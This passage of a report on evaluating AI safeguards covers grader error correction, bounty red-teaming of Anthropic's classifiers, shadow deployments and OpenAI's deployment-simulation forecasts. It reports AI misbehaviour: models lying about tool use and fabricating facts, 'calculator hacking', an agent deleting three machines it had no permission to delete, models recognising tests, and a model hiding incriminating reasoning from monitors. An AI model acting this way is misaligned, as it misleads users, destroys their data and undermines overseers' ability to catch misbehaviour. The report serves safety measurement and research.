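Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the share of harmful replies changes, but it requires the grader's recall and specificity to stay the same. If an attack produces garbled text, for example, the grader's specificity might drop from 95% to 85%. The grader would then flag 15.65% of replies from a model whose true rate is 1%, and correcting with the old error rates would give 14.2%. A drop in recall, as in the earlier example of a new phrasing, makes the corrected rate too low.

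Graders can also make different errors on different models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one language model grade two others' answers to biology questions. He measured the grader's quality as recall plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The result was 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on the other's. Correcting a model's score for grader error involves dividing by this number, so when the grader is weak, any mistake in its estimated error rates is magnified. When Fiedler used the error rates from one model to correct both scores, the comparison could favour the wrong model with high statistical confidence.

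The grader in a recent safety benchmark must have had different error rates on the benchmark than on the labelled replies used to check it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models and found unsafe replies to 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of attacks. On a separate set of human-labelled replies, its grader missed 16.4% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With those error rates, it should have flagged about 38% of the benchmark replies even if every one was safe. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which corrects a measured rate for grader error, gives impossible true rates of minus 59% for plain requests and minus 42% for attacks.

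Analysts sometimes replace a negative estimate with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does in a study of scientific reviews. Here that would mean reporting that no model gave an unsafe reply. It makes more sense to treat a large negative estimate as evidence that the error rates are wrong. Maple and colleagues warn against treating their absolute rates as precise, but consider the grader stable enough to compare models. That is doubtful if its errors vary between models as much as Fiedler's did. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it, and Maple and colleagues list grader error as one possible reason.

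### Checking and improving the grader

The most direct way to correct for grader errors is to have people label a random sample of the replies the grader scored, including ones it passed. Suppose the grader flags 10% of 10,000 replies. In a random sample of 500, it flags 50, but people judge only 30 harmful. The grader therefore overstates the rate by about 4 percentage points, and the corrected rate is 6%. This method, a simple form of prediction-powered inference, doesn't rely on error rates measured on another model or attack. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) illustrates it with an invented study of writing feedback, in which the grader agrees closely with people but favours long answers. The correction changes the result from "no measurable effect" to an improvement.

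The people labelling the sample shouldn't see the grader's verdict. SARSteer's annotators didn't see it, but *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict and could have swayed people towards agreeing with it. A sample can also be too small to be useful for correction. That paper had only three human-labelled examples of one kind for a film dataset, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero.

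Rubrics, which give the grader specific things to check, seem to help. In Mu's comparison, JADES and a rubric-based version of StrongREJECT did better than graders that asked the same language model for a single verdict. Bounty programmes for human attackers also use rubrics. But even with a rubric, Maple and colleagues' grader wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe replies. Their rubric has one score for whether a reply treats harm as acceptable and another for whether it helps someone cause harm. People also found it hard to apply. Nine reviewers had an agreement score of 0.88 on whether a reply was unsafe, but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two separate scores.

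Using several graders helps if they make different mistakes. For *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to computer break-ins, three language models graded the work with a shared rubric. Their average scores correlated at 0.96 with those of a human security expert. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, by contrast, averaging the graders' scores didn't produce a clear correlation with human ratings, and on some requests the graders agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. One grader's accuracy fell to 17% on replies that the other three all misjudged. Developers therefore can't replace human labels with agreement between graders.

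Whichever grader developers use, they should publish its recall and false positive rate beside the result, along with the number and source of the human labels. Fiedler recommends reporting grader quality separately for each model, with confidence intervals. Publishing these measurements is useful even when the grader is poor. If Maple and colleagues had published only the 11.08% and 18.65%, nobody outside the project could have discovered that the grader's measured errors don't fit its results.

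## Tests by human attackers and trials on live traffic

Suppose a developer tests its classifier on 1,000 past jailbreaks and the classifier stops 990 of them, for an attack success rate of 1%. Live use would match that rate if attackers picked from the same 1,000 at random and gave up after one try, but real attackers reuse whatever works. Once somebody finds one of the ten that get through, or invents another, they can use it every time and share it. Among the people who have it, the success rate could be close to 100%.

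The people who wrote those 1,000 attacks were also trying to break some other system. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had people attack one version of a control for two months, then replayed a tenth of their prompts against an improved version. Fewer got through, but Sharma and colleagues warn that this result may not be representative because nobody had yet tried to break the improved version. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that many published defences have failed against attacks designed specifically for them.

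Developers therefore invite people to attack the finished control and measure how hard they find it.

### Measuring how hard a control is to break

Successes per thousand attempts are easy to count from logs. But an attempt is usually a single message, so the rate depends on how testers work. If a tester uses a program to send ten times as many messages in an afternoon and finds the same weakness, the control will look ten times as strong.

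The hours testers need for a first successful attack are a closer measure of the effort a real attacker would have to make. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models and their safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes two models released six months apart. Davies's team at AISI took about 10 minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second, which AISI reports as a 40-fold increase.

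Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and his examples show why. The first model failed so quickly because an attack that was already public worked on it. On another model, his team needed about five hours to get answers about biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other kinds of harm, so an average over all harmful requests would misrepresent both. These times also measure only how long it takes to discover an attack, and someone who copies a published one may need just minutes.

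Researchers must also decide what counts as a successful attack, because a model may comply and still give an answer too vague to use. Sharma and colleagues put each forbidden question to a model without safeguards and had a language model list the key facts in its answers. A grader then counted how many of those facts appeared in the answer a tester obtained. The attack succeeded if that answer scored at least half the average score of the answers given without safeguards.

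Clymer and colleagues, whose safety case for a hypothetical developer appeared earlier, draw a curve for each tester, with hours spent on one axis and the number of harmful requests fulfilled on the other. A request can count as partly fulfilled, from 0 for a useless answer to 1 for an answer as helpful as the unguarded model's. Because account bans would keep interrupting the testers, the developer doesn't enforce them. Instead, it tells testers when they would have been banned and adds the time that a separate team needed to get a new account. A curve is more useful than one number because it shows whether an attack that first succeeds after ten hours works on only one request or on all of them.

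### Anthropic's bounty programme and public demonstration

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed results of this kind. Its Constitutional Classifiers are misuse classifiers trained on artificial examples. A language model writes these examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In the original version, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the reply as the model produced it.

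In a January 2025 study, Sharma and colleagues describe a bounty programme in which Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for each report of a weakness. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 became active. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a subject. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

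The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours testing, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. No report answered more than five in as much detail as the unguarded model.

By the rule of three, seeing no complete success in 4,720 hours is still compatible with a true rate as high as about one every 1,600 hours. That many hours would be a lot of work for one person, but the users of a popular product could easily reach it together.

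The result also applied to a control that Anthropic couldn't have sold, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. The bounty testers hadn't attacked that version, and the evidence that it worked came from a fixed set of about 10,000 artificial attacks. The success rate of those attacks was 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them. No single way of altering the questions got the model to answer all ten, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the new version also protected against universal jailbreaks.

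The next month, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system of this kind, which again guarded against questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it in a week. For five days nobody got through all eight questions. Then four people did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 4.4% success rate on the fixed set did not indicate how soon this would happen.

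The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in live use it could have looked for users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weakness. Bounty testers, however, may stop too early. Sharma and colleagues paid out as soon as an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, and they think people with more to gain might find stronger attacks.

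Human testers can also find faults that a classifier's test set would miss. One bounty report looked like a complete success, but Anthropic found that a software bug had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the reply, so the user received harmful text even though the classifier had made the right decision. Sharma and colleagues also found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grader's scoring, and that many of the answers were much less useful than their scores implied.

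### Four systems and 21 serious failures

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four systems that Anthropic had put through bounty testing:

- The older design has separate classifiers for requests and replies.
- The exchange classifier reads each reply together with the request that led to it.
- The two-stage system screens everything with a cheap classifier and sends about 10% of traffic to a stronger one.
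- The final system replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, like those that Google DeepMind tested for Gemini, and combines the probe's score with the stronger classifier's.

Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious failure when one attack answered more than five of eight questions at half the unguarded detail or better. They give the number of failures and attempts for each system, from which one can calculate confidence intervals:

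| System | Model it protected | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Final | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

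The intervals assume that failures follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If μ is the expected number of failures, the probability of seeing none is e<sup>−μ</sup> and the probability of seeing exactly one is μe<sup>−μ</sup>. For the final system, the upper limit is the μ at which one failure or fewer would have a probability of only 2.5%:

e<sup>−μ</sup>(1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 5.57.

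Dividing the upper limit on μ, the expected number of failures, by 0.198 million attempts gives 28.1 failures per million. The lower limit is the value of μ at which the probability of one or more failures would be 2.5%. That value is about 0.025, or 0.1 failures per million attempts.

The final system's measured rate is about a quarter of the older design's, but all four intervals overlap. Overlapping intervals don't prove that the systems are equally strong, so it is better to test the difference directly. The final system had 22% of the two systems' combined attempts and one of their 14 failures. If both were equally hard to break, the final system would have had at most one of those failures about 15% of the time, so few researchers would accept this result as proof of an improvement.

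Pooling the three newer systems makes the case stronger. Together they had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate, and luck alone would produce a result at least this favourable about 4% of the time. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because nobody planned this comparison in advance and the calculation treats every attempt as independent. A tester who is close to a working attack may send hundreds of related messages and then report several versions of it.

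Anthropic also changed the programme between systems. Before testing the two-stage system, it replaced four of the eight questions. In the 2025 study, only four reports succeeded on one question, while more than 30 succeeded on another, so replacing a few questions can easily change how many attacks get past five. Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that got answers to only some of the questions. It gave testers sample questions with their grading rules, which it found improved the submissions. This help probably made the newer systems look weaker than they would have under the old rules. The effect of the new rewards is harder to guess, because an attack that got answers to six questions counted as a serious failure but now earned less.

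The systems also protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much when comparing the older design with the exchange classifier, because the earlier study had found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. A more capable model may still give better answers once an attack gets past the classifiers. To isolate the control's effect, Anthropic could randomly assign testers to an old or a new system over the same period, with the same questions, rewards and model.

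The systems rank differently by how many hours the attacks took to find, and the exchange classifier looks strongest by this measure. For the older design, four attacks got answers to all eight questions at half detail, and they took 27 hours on average to find. The exchange classifier had only one such attack, which took 100 hours. Serious failures of the two-stage system took 33 hours on average, and the final system's only serious failure took 30.

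Cunningham and colleagues point out that the final system's quickest failure took longer than any other system's. But the final system had only one failure, and the quickest of 13 will usually be quicker than a single one. The 30 hours it took also include only the time reported by the person who succeeded. All the testers together spent about 1,736 hours on the system and found one serious failure, and the hours of those who found nothing are part of the effort. Cunningham and colleagues prefer the rate per attempt because they expect the other measures to depend more on how much testing a system receives.

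No attack on the final system got answers to all eight questions at half detail. By the rule of three, complete failures could still happen as often as once every 580 hours. To show with 95% confidence that they happen less than once in 10,000 hours, Anthropic would need about 30,000 hours of testing without one.

### Whose hours they were

The bounty testers also found no complete failure in the two-stage system. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. Because the two groups got different results against the same control, a target such as "no complete failure in 2,000 hours" can't be tested until it specifies the testers, their tools and their pay.

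The choice of testers should depend on which attackers the developer is worried about. Clymer and colleagues consider novices with less than $30,000, and their safety case explicitly claims that the testers are on average more competent than such people, competitively resourced and well motivated. A bounty programme full of professionals may meet that standard easily. But a novice can also use an attack that an expert has published or sold, in which case the expert's skill matters rather than the novice's. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer continues testing after release and also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might pay. Any serious target needs something like this, because a test before release can't measure what attackers will be able to buy six months later.

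AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested up to December 2025. In February 2026, it announced an automated method that produces them for the best-defended systems. Automation makes results measured in hours harder to compare, because an hour of human work and an hour of running a program are very different amounts of effort. Davies expects attackers to keep improving as defenders do. If he is right, a result of seven hours in 2027 will indicate a different strength of control than the same result in 2025, and the developer would have to retest an old system with current testers to measure the difference.

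AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps for collecting and using such evidence. First, the developer states what its safeguards must prevent, ideally naming the attackers it expects and its assumptions. Second, it describes the safeguards it plans to use. Third, it gathers evidence that they are sufficient, which outsiders either produce or review. Fourth, it plans regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks may weaken a control that was good enough at release. Fifth, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards are sufficient, and preferably lets outsiders criticise the justification.

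These steps would have exposed the main weakness in the early case for Constitutional Classifiers, where people attacked one version but the version that was practical to use was tested on a fixed set. But the steps don't include a pass mark. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published three months later, discusses which measures to use and where to set their thresholds, and presents Clymer and colleagues' method as one way to decide.

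Companies still don't report comparable figures. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It recommends that developers use a standard form to report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once they do. Developers should do this for each major way they offer a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

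### Running a classifier on live traffic without acting on it

Attackers can show how a control fails, but not how often it would interfere with ordinary users. A developer can estimate that with a shadow deployment, in which the control runs on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. Anthropic ran the final system this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

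A month of traffic gives much better evidence about refusals than the 2025 study did, because it leaves little room for sampling error and contains real users' requests. The 0.38-point increase in that study amounts to about 19 conversations out of 5,000 and wasn't statistically significant.

The live figures can also be compared with a forecast, which is rare. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the older design and the exchange classifier so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In their first week of live use, the older design refused 0.073% of requests and the exchange classifier 0.038%. At 10 million requests a day, those rates would mean 7,300 and 3,800 refusals, compared with a forecast of 10,000 for each.

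The refusal rates measured on WildChat were the right order of magnitude, but they were about 1.4 times the live rate for one system and 2.6 times for the other, so no single correction factor would have fixed both forecasts. The systems had the same score on WildChat, yet one refused nearly twice as much live traffic as the other. Part of the difference may come from the traffic, since they protected different models. Users had fewer requests refused than forecast, but if Anthropic was willing to refuse 0.1% of live requests, it could have used lower thresholds and might have caught more attacks.

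The 0.05% from the shadow deployment is a flag rate. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system refused, which includes harmful requests that it was right to flag. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, instead describes it as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false positive rate. False alarms can't exceed 0.05% of traffic, and if a fifth of the flags were correct, they would make up only 0.04%.

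The same summary reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate from the original system's 0.38%. But the 0.38% was an increase over an unguarded model, measured on a small sample with classifiers that used a different constitution. On live traffic, Cunningham and colleagues measured refusal rates of 0.073% for the older design and 0.050% for the final system, a drop of about a third.

As in the earlier biology example, a low average false-positive rate can also hide a high rate for users who ask about one subject. In the 2025 study, the classifiers' extra false positives were more noticeable on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. A developer could measure this effect directly in a shadow deployment by having reviewers label a sample of flagged requests and reporting the results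 by subject.

Even then, the trial would give no information about live recall. Suppose the final system flags 5,000 of 10 million requests, and reviewers establish that exactly 100 of the flags are correct. Recall was 95% if the traffic contained 105 harmful requests, but 0.1% if it contained 100,000. The flag rate is the same in both cases, and the false positive rate is about 0.049%. Only the costly kind of search through unflagged requests described earlier could distinguish the two cases.

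A shadow deployment also can't show how people will adapt to a control, because someone whose request the new classifier flags gets the same reply as they would have without it. When the developer turns the control on, some people will start rephrasing their requests or looking for a way around it. The flag rate may then rise because they keep retrying, or fall because they have found a way to avoid being flagged.

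## Forecasting live behaviour by replaying real conversations

A shadow deployment suits a classifier, which can score live traffic without affecting anyone. Refusal training is harder to test this way because it is part of the model that writes the replies. A developer can instead replay real conversations by taking ones that users had with the old model, removing the last reply, and having the unreleased model write a new one that no user sees. The share of new replies that break the developer's rules is a forecast of how often the model will break them in live use.

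Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) call this method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They tested it on four successive models behind ChatGPT, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They then compared their forecasts with what the models did after release.

### From old conversations to a forecast

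The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to live use.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, freezes the graders' instructions, and counts. If the graders flag 25 replies in 100,000 as hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.
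5. After release, the same graders score the new model's real replies, and the developer compares the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the others are kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search or claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which judged only the last reply in each conversation. For the dishonest behaviours, it also read the model's written reasoning.

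The rates for disallowed content depend on refusal training, but they aren't miss rates. A rate of 25 hateful replies per 100,000 could come from 25 requests that the model fulfils in full, or from 2,500 requests of which it refuses 99%.

### Fixing the forecasts before seeing the results

To avoid fitting their method to the results, Williams and colleagues preregistered their GPT-5.4 forecasts, scoring rules and statistical tests on a public website on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until the next day. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

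The team expected the simulation to beat two simpler methods. One uses each behaviour's rate with the previous model as the forecast. The other estimates the live rate from the new model's score on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved.

If a method forecasts a rate p, and graders then flag K of N live replies, its score is

−(K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)) / N.

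A lower score is better, because it means that the forecast made the actual count more probable. The team averaged the difference in scores over all behaviours. To see whether luck could explain the average, they reversed the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counted how often the result was at least as favourable to the simulation. That share is the p-value:

| Version of the forecasts | Against "nothing changes" | Against difficult prompts |
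|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, results still unseen | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after the results | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The last row exists because the team found two mistakes in its comparison figures after seeing the results. One was an error in the calculation for the difficult prompts, and the other was a live rate copied as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both corrections made the simulation look worse, which is a reason to trust the team's reporting. But as Williams and colleagues say, the corrections also mean that the simulation's final advantage over the difficult prompts no longer counts as a confirmed prediction. No version of the forecasts convincingly beat the assumption that nothing changes, and the forecasts made before release didn't convincingly beat the difficult prompts either.

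### How close the forecasts came

The simulation did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. When the live rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the difficult prompts. Across all 20 behaviours, including those that the difficult prompts don't cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

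There are only thirteen cases, and only four come from GPT-5.4. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism, where the prompts produced no violations from any model and so gave no direction, which counted as a miss each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of the ten remaining cases and the difficult prompts in seven.

Before release, a developer can't know which live rates will change, so it also needs to know how far to trust a large predicted change. In the published rates for disallowed content, the simulated rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases. The live rate moved in the same direction in 10 of them, but by a factor of 1.5 or more in only 7. A large predicted change is therefore a good reason to investigate, though it predicts the size of the live change poorly.

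The forecasts and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, where a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 100 to 200. A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are common in every model and others are rare in every model. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that nothing changes.

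Individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from excellent to very poor (all rates are per 100,000 replies):

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
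| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for information. This behaviour was about 21 times as common as forecast. A developer relying on the simulation would have expected it almost to disappear, but it tripled.

The simulation predicted 11 of the 20 behaviours better than assuming no change did, but its average score was slightly worse. The scoring rule gives most weight to common behaviours, and the simulation would have the better average if just one behaviour, fabricating facts, were left out. The p-value of 0.66 is therefore not proof that the simulation is useless. Its estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4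 often behaved much like GPT-5.2, and that the simulation has a constant bias, which matters most when behaviour changes little.

The team also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 2.9 replies per 100,000. A behaviour that common would appear 20 times on average in the 700,000 conversations they sampled from GPT-5.4, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new. This result depends on the audit noticing anything that appears at least ten times, and the only evidence that it does comes from one behaviour, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1 and which the audit would have found in a simulation of that model's release.

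### Separating two causes of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs technically from live use, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations.

Suppose GPT-5.4 shows some behaviour 30 times per 100,000 in live use, 15 times when it replays its own conversations and 20 times when it replays GPT-5.2's. Live use and the first replay involve the same model and the same kind of conversation, so the twofold difference comes from the replay environment. The two replays share an environment, so the difference between 15 and 20 comes from the conversations. The replay environment lowers the rate and GPT-5.2's conversations raise it, so the errors partly cancel and the forecast of 20 is too low by a factor of only 1.5.

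For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software than it uses to serve live users. It has since corrected this mismatch.

This is encouraging, because engineers can improve software more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But the result applies to ordinary users moving between similar chatbots within a few months, so it provides little evidence about attackers or about a model that people use in a completely new way. Even under a single model, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest replaying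 the most recent conversations available.

### Whether models behave differently in tests

Even a test on perfectly representative requests would mislead if the model recognised it as a test (known as evaluation awareness) and behaved better as a result. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues measured this recognition in GPT-5.2 by showing complete records of its work to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy marked 98.9–100% of traditional test runs as tests, whether they involved coding, mathematics or temptations to deceive, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The main clues were in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

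Other monitors read GPT-5.2's reasoning. In 1.2–26.8% of runs testing whether it behaves as its developer intends, the model wrote that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how somebody might grade or oversee it in 62–76% of test runs and 0.12% of real conversations. On every measure, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

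These results show that GPT-5.2 can recognise traditional tests, but not how much that changes its behaviour. A model that can identify a test when asked may never consider the possibility while doing a task. The monitors judged that reasoning about being tested influenced the model's decisions more often in traditional tests than in replays, but this is one language model's interpretation of another's reasoning. Comparing a model's behaviour on the same task with and without signs of a test would give better evidence. Evaluation awareness can't easily explain why the difficult prompts forecast changes less well than the simulation, because those prompts also come from real conversations.

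Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some behavioural tests. Schoen works at Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI. OpenAI describes a joint study in which special training reduced covert actions by the o3 model from 13% of test runs to 0.4%, but warns that the model's growing ability to recognise tests may have affected this result.

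Apollo also tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra's output referred to being evaluated much more often than its predecessor's did. According to the AI publication Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

Replays of ordinary conversations avoid much of this problem. But if models tend to mistake unusual or dangerous requests for tests, the problem may remain in the conversations that matter most, and an average of 5% over all traffic could easily hide it.

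### Simulated tools for coding agents

Agents are harder to replay because they change files, send messages and use online services. A developer can rarely restore all of these to their earlier state. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could also cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the result of each action in about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. To make the results realistic, they let the simulator consult the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier actions and their results, and read-only versions of online services.

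A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared a real and a simulated version of the same work and tried to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were also similar to those in real use. This is better evidence because the developer wants to forecast those rates.

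The original record helps less when the new model approaches a task differently from the old one. Models with new abilities are most likely to do this, and they are also the models whose behaviour a developer most needs to forecast.

### A public stand-in for private conversations

Outside researchers can replay public ChatGPT conversations, though not private ones. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected a million conversations for WildChat by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their conversations anonymously. Anthropic used WildChat to set its classifiers' thresholds.

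Williams and colleagues had three models each replay 100,000 WildChat conversations. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They were also right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic's forecasts of refusal rates from WildChat were off by similar factors, so errors of this size may be normal for that collection.

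Individual forecasts can be off by much more than the average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. If the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the live rate could be from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. For six behaviours that mostly concern agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

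Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for dishonest behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

WildChat, a public collection of conversations, does allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to flag answers as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial, high-stakes conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. This may be because common failures help to predict dangerous ones, or because Petri's overall score itself depends mostly on common failures. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI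 judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using a different OpenAI model as the judge barely changed the ranking, but that can't rule out a bias that both judges share.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts in its system cards, the reports on safety testing that accompany its models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would potentially break the rules on harassment. The card described the method as "still experimental".

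Nobody has published a fair check of that forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company had since changed the simulation too much to compare the old forecasts with GPT-5.5's live rates. The card forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but finds no significant difference in harassment between simulations of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the drop from 56 to 8.6 therefore probably comes from a change in measurement rather than better behaviour.

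OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors common to both cancel out. It also has the old model replay its own conversations, as Williams and colleagues did with GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no calculator hacking, but an earlier version of the method underestimated that behaviour 21-fold, so this forecast is among those that most need checking after release.

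Real use has partly confirmed the forecast for coding agents. In simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously harmful actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored its employees' use of the model. In one real case, the agent couldn't find three virtual machines that it had permission to delete, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others. The tool simulation was less convincing this time. A judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol mistook the simulated work for the real work in 42% of comparisons.

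OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, as OpenAI's monitors did in earlier simulations, part of the drop could be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour.

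### What a replay leaves out

A replay can't forecast behaviour that the old conversations don't provoke. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, 200,000 replies without a failure would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5 per 100,000. Replaying more of the risky conversations and reweighting the results could help measure rare failures, but not the effects of new abilities. If a new model is the first that can manage a user's bank account, the old conversations won't contain instructions to move money.

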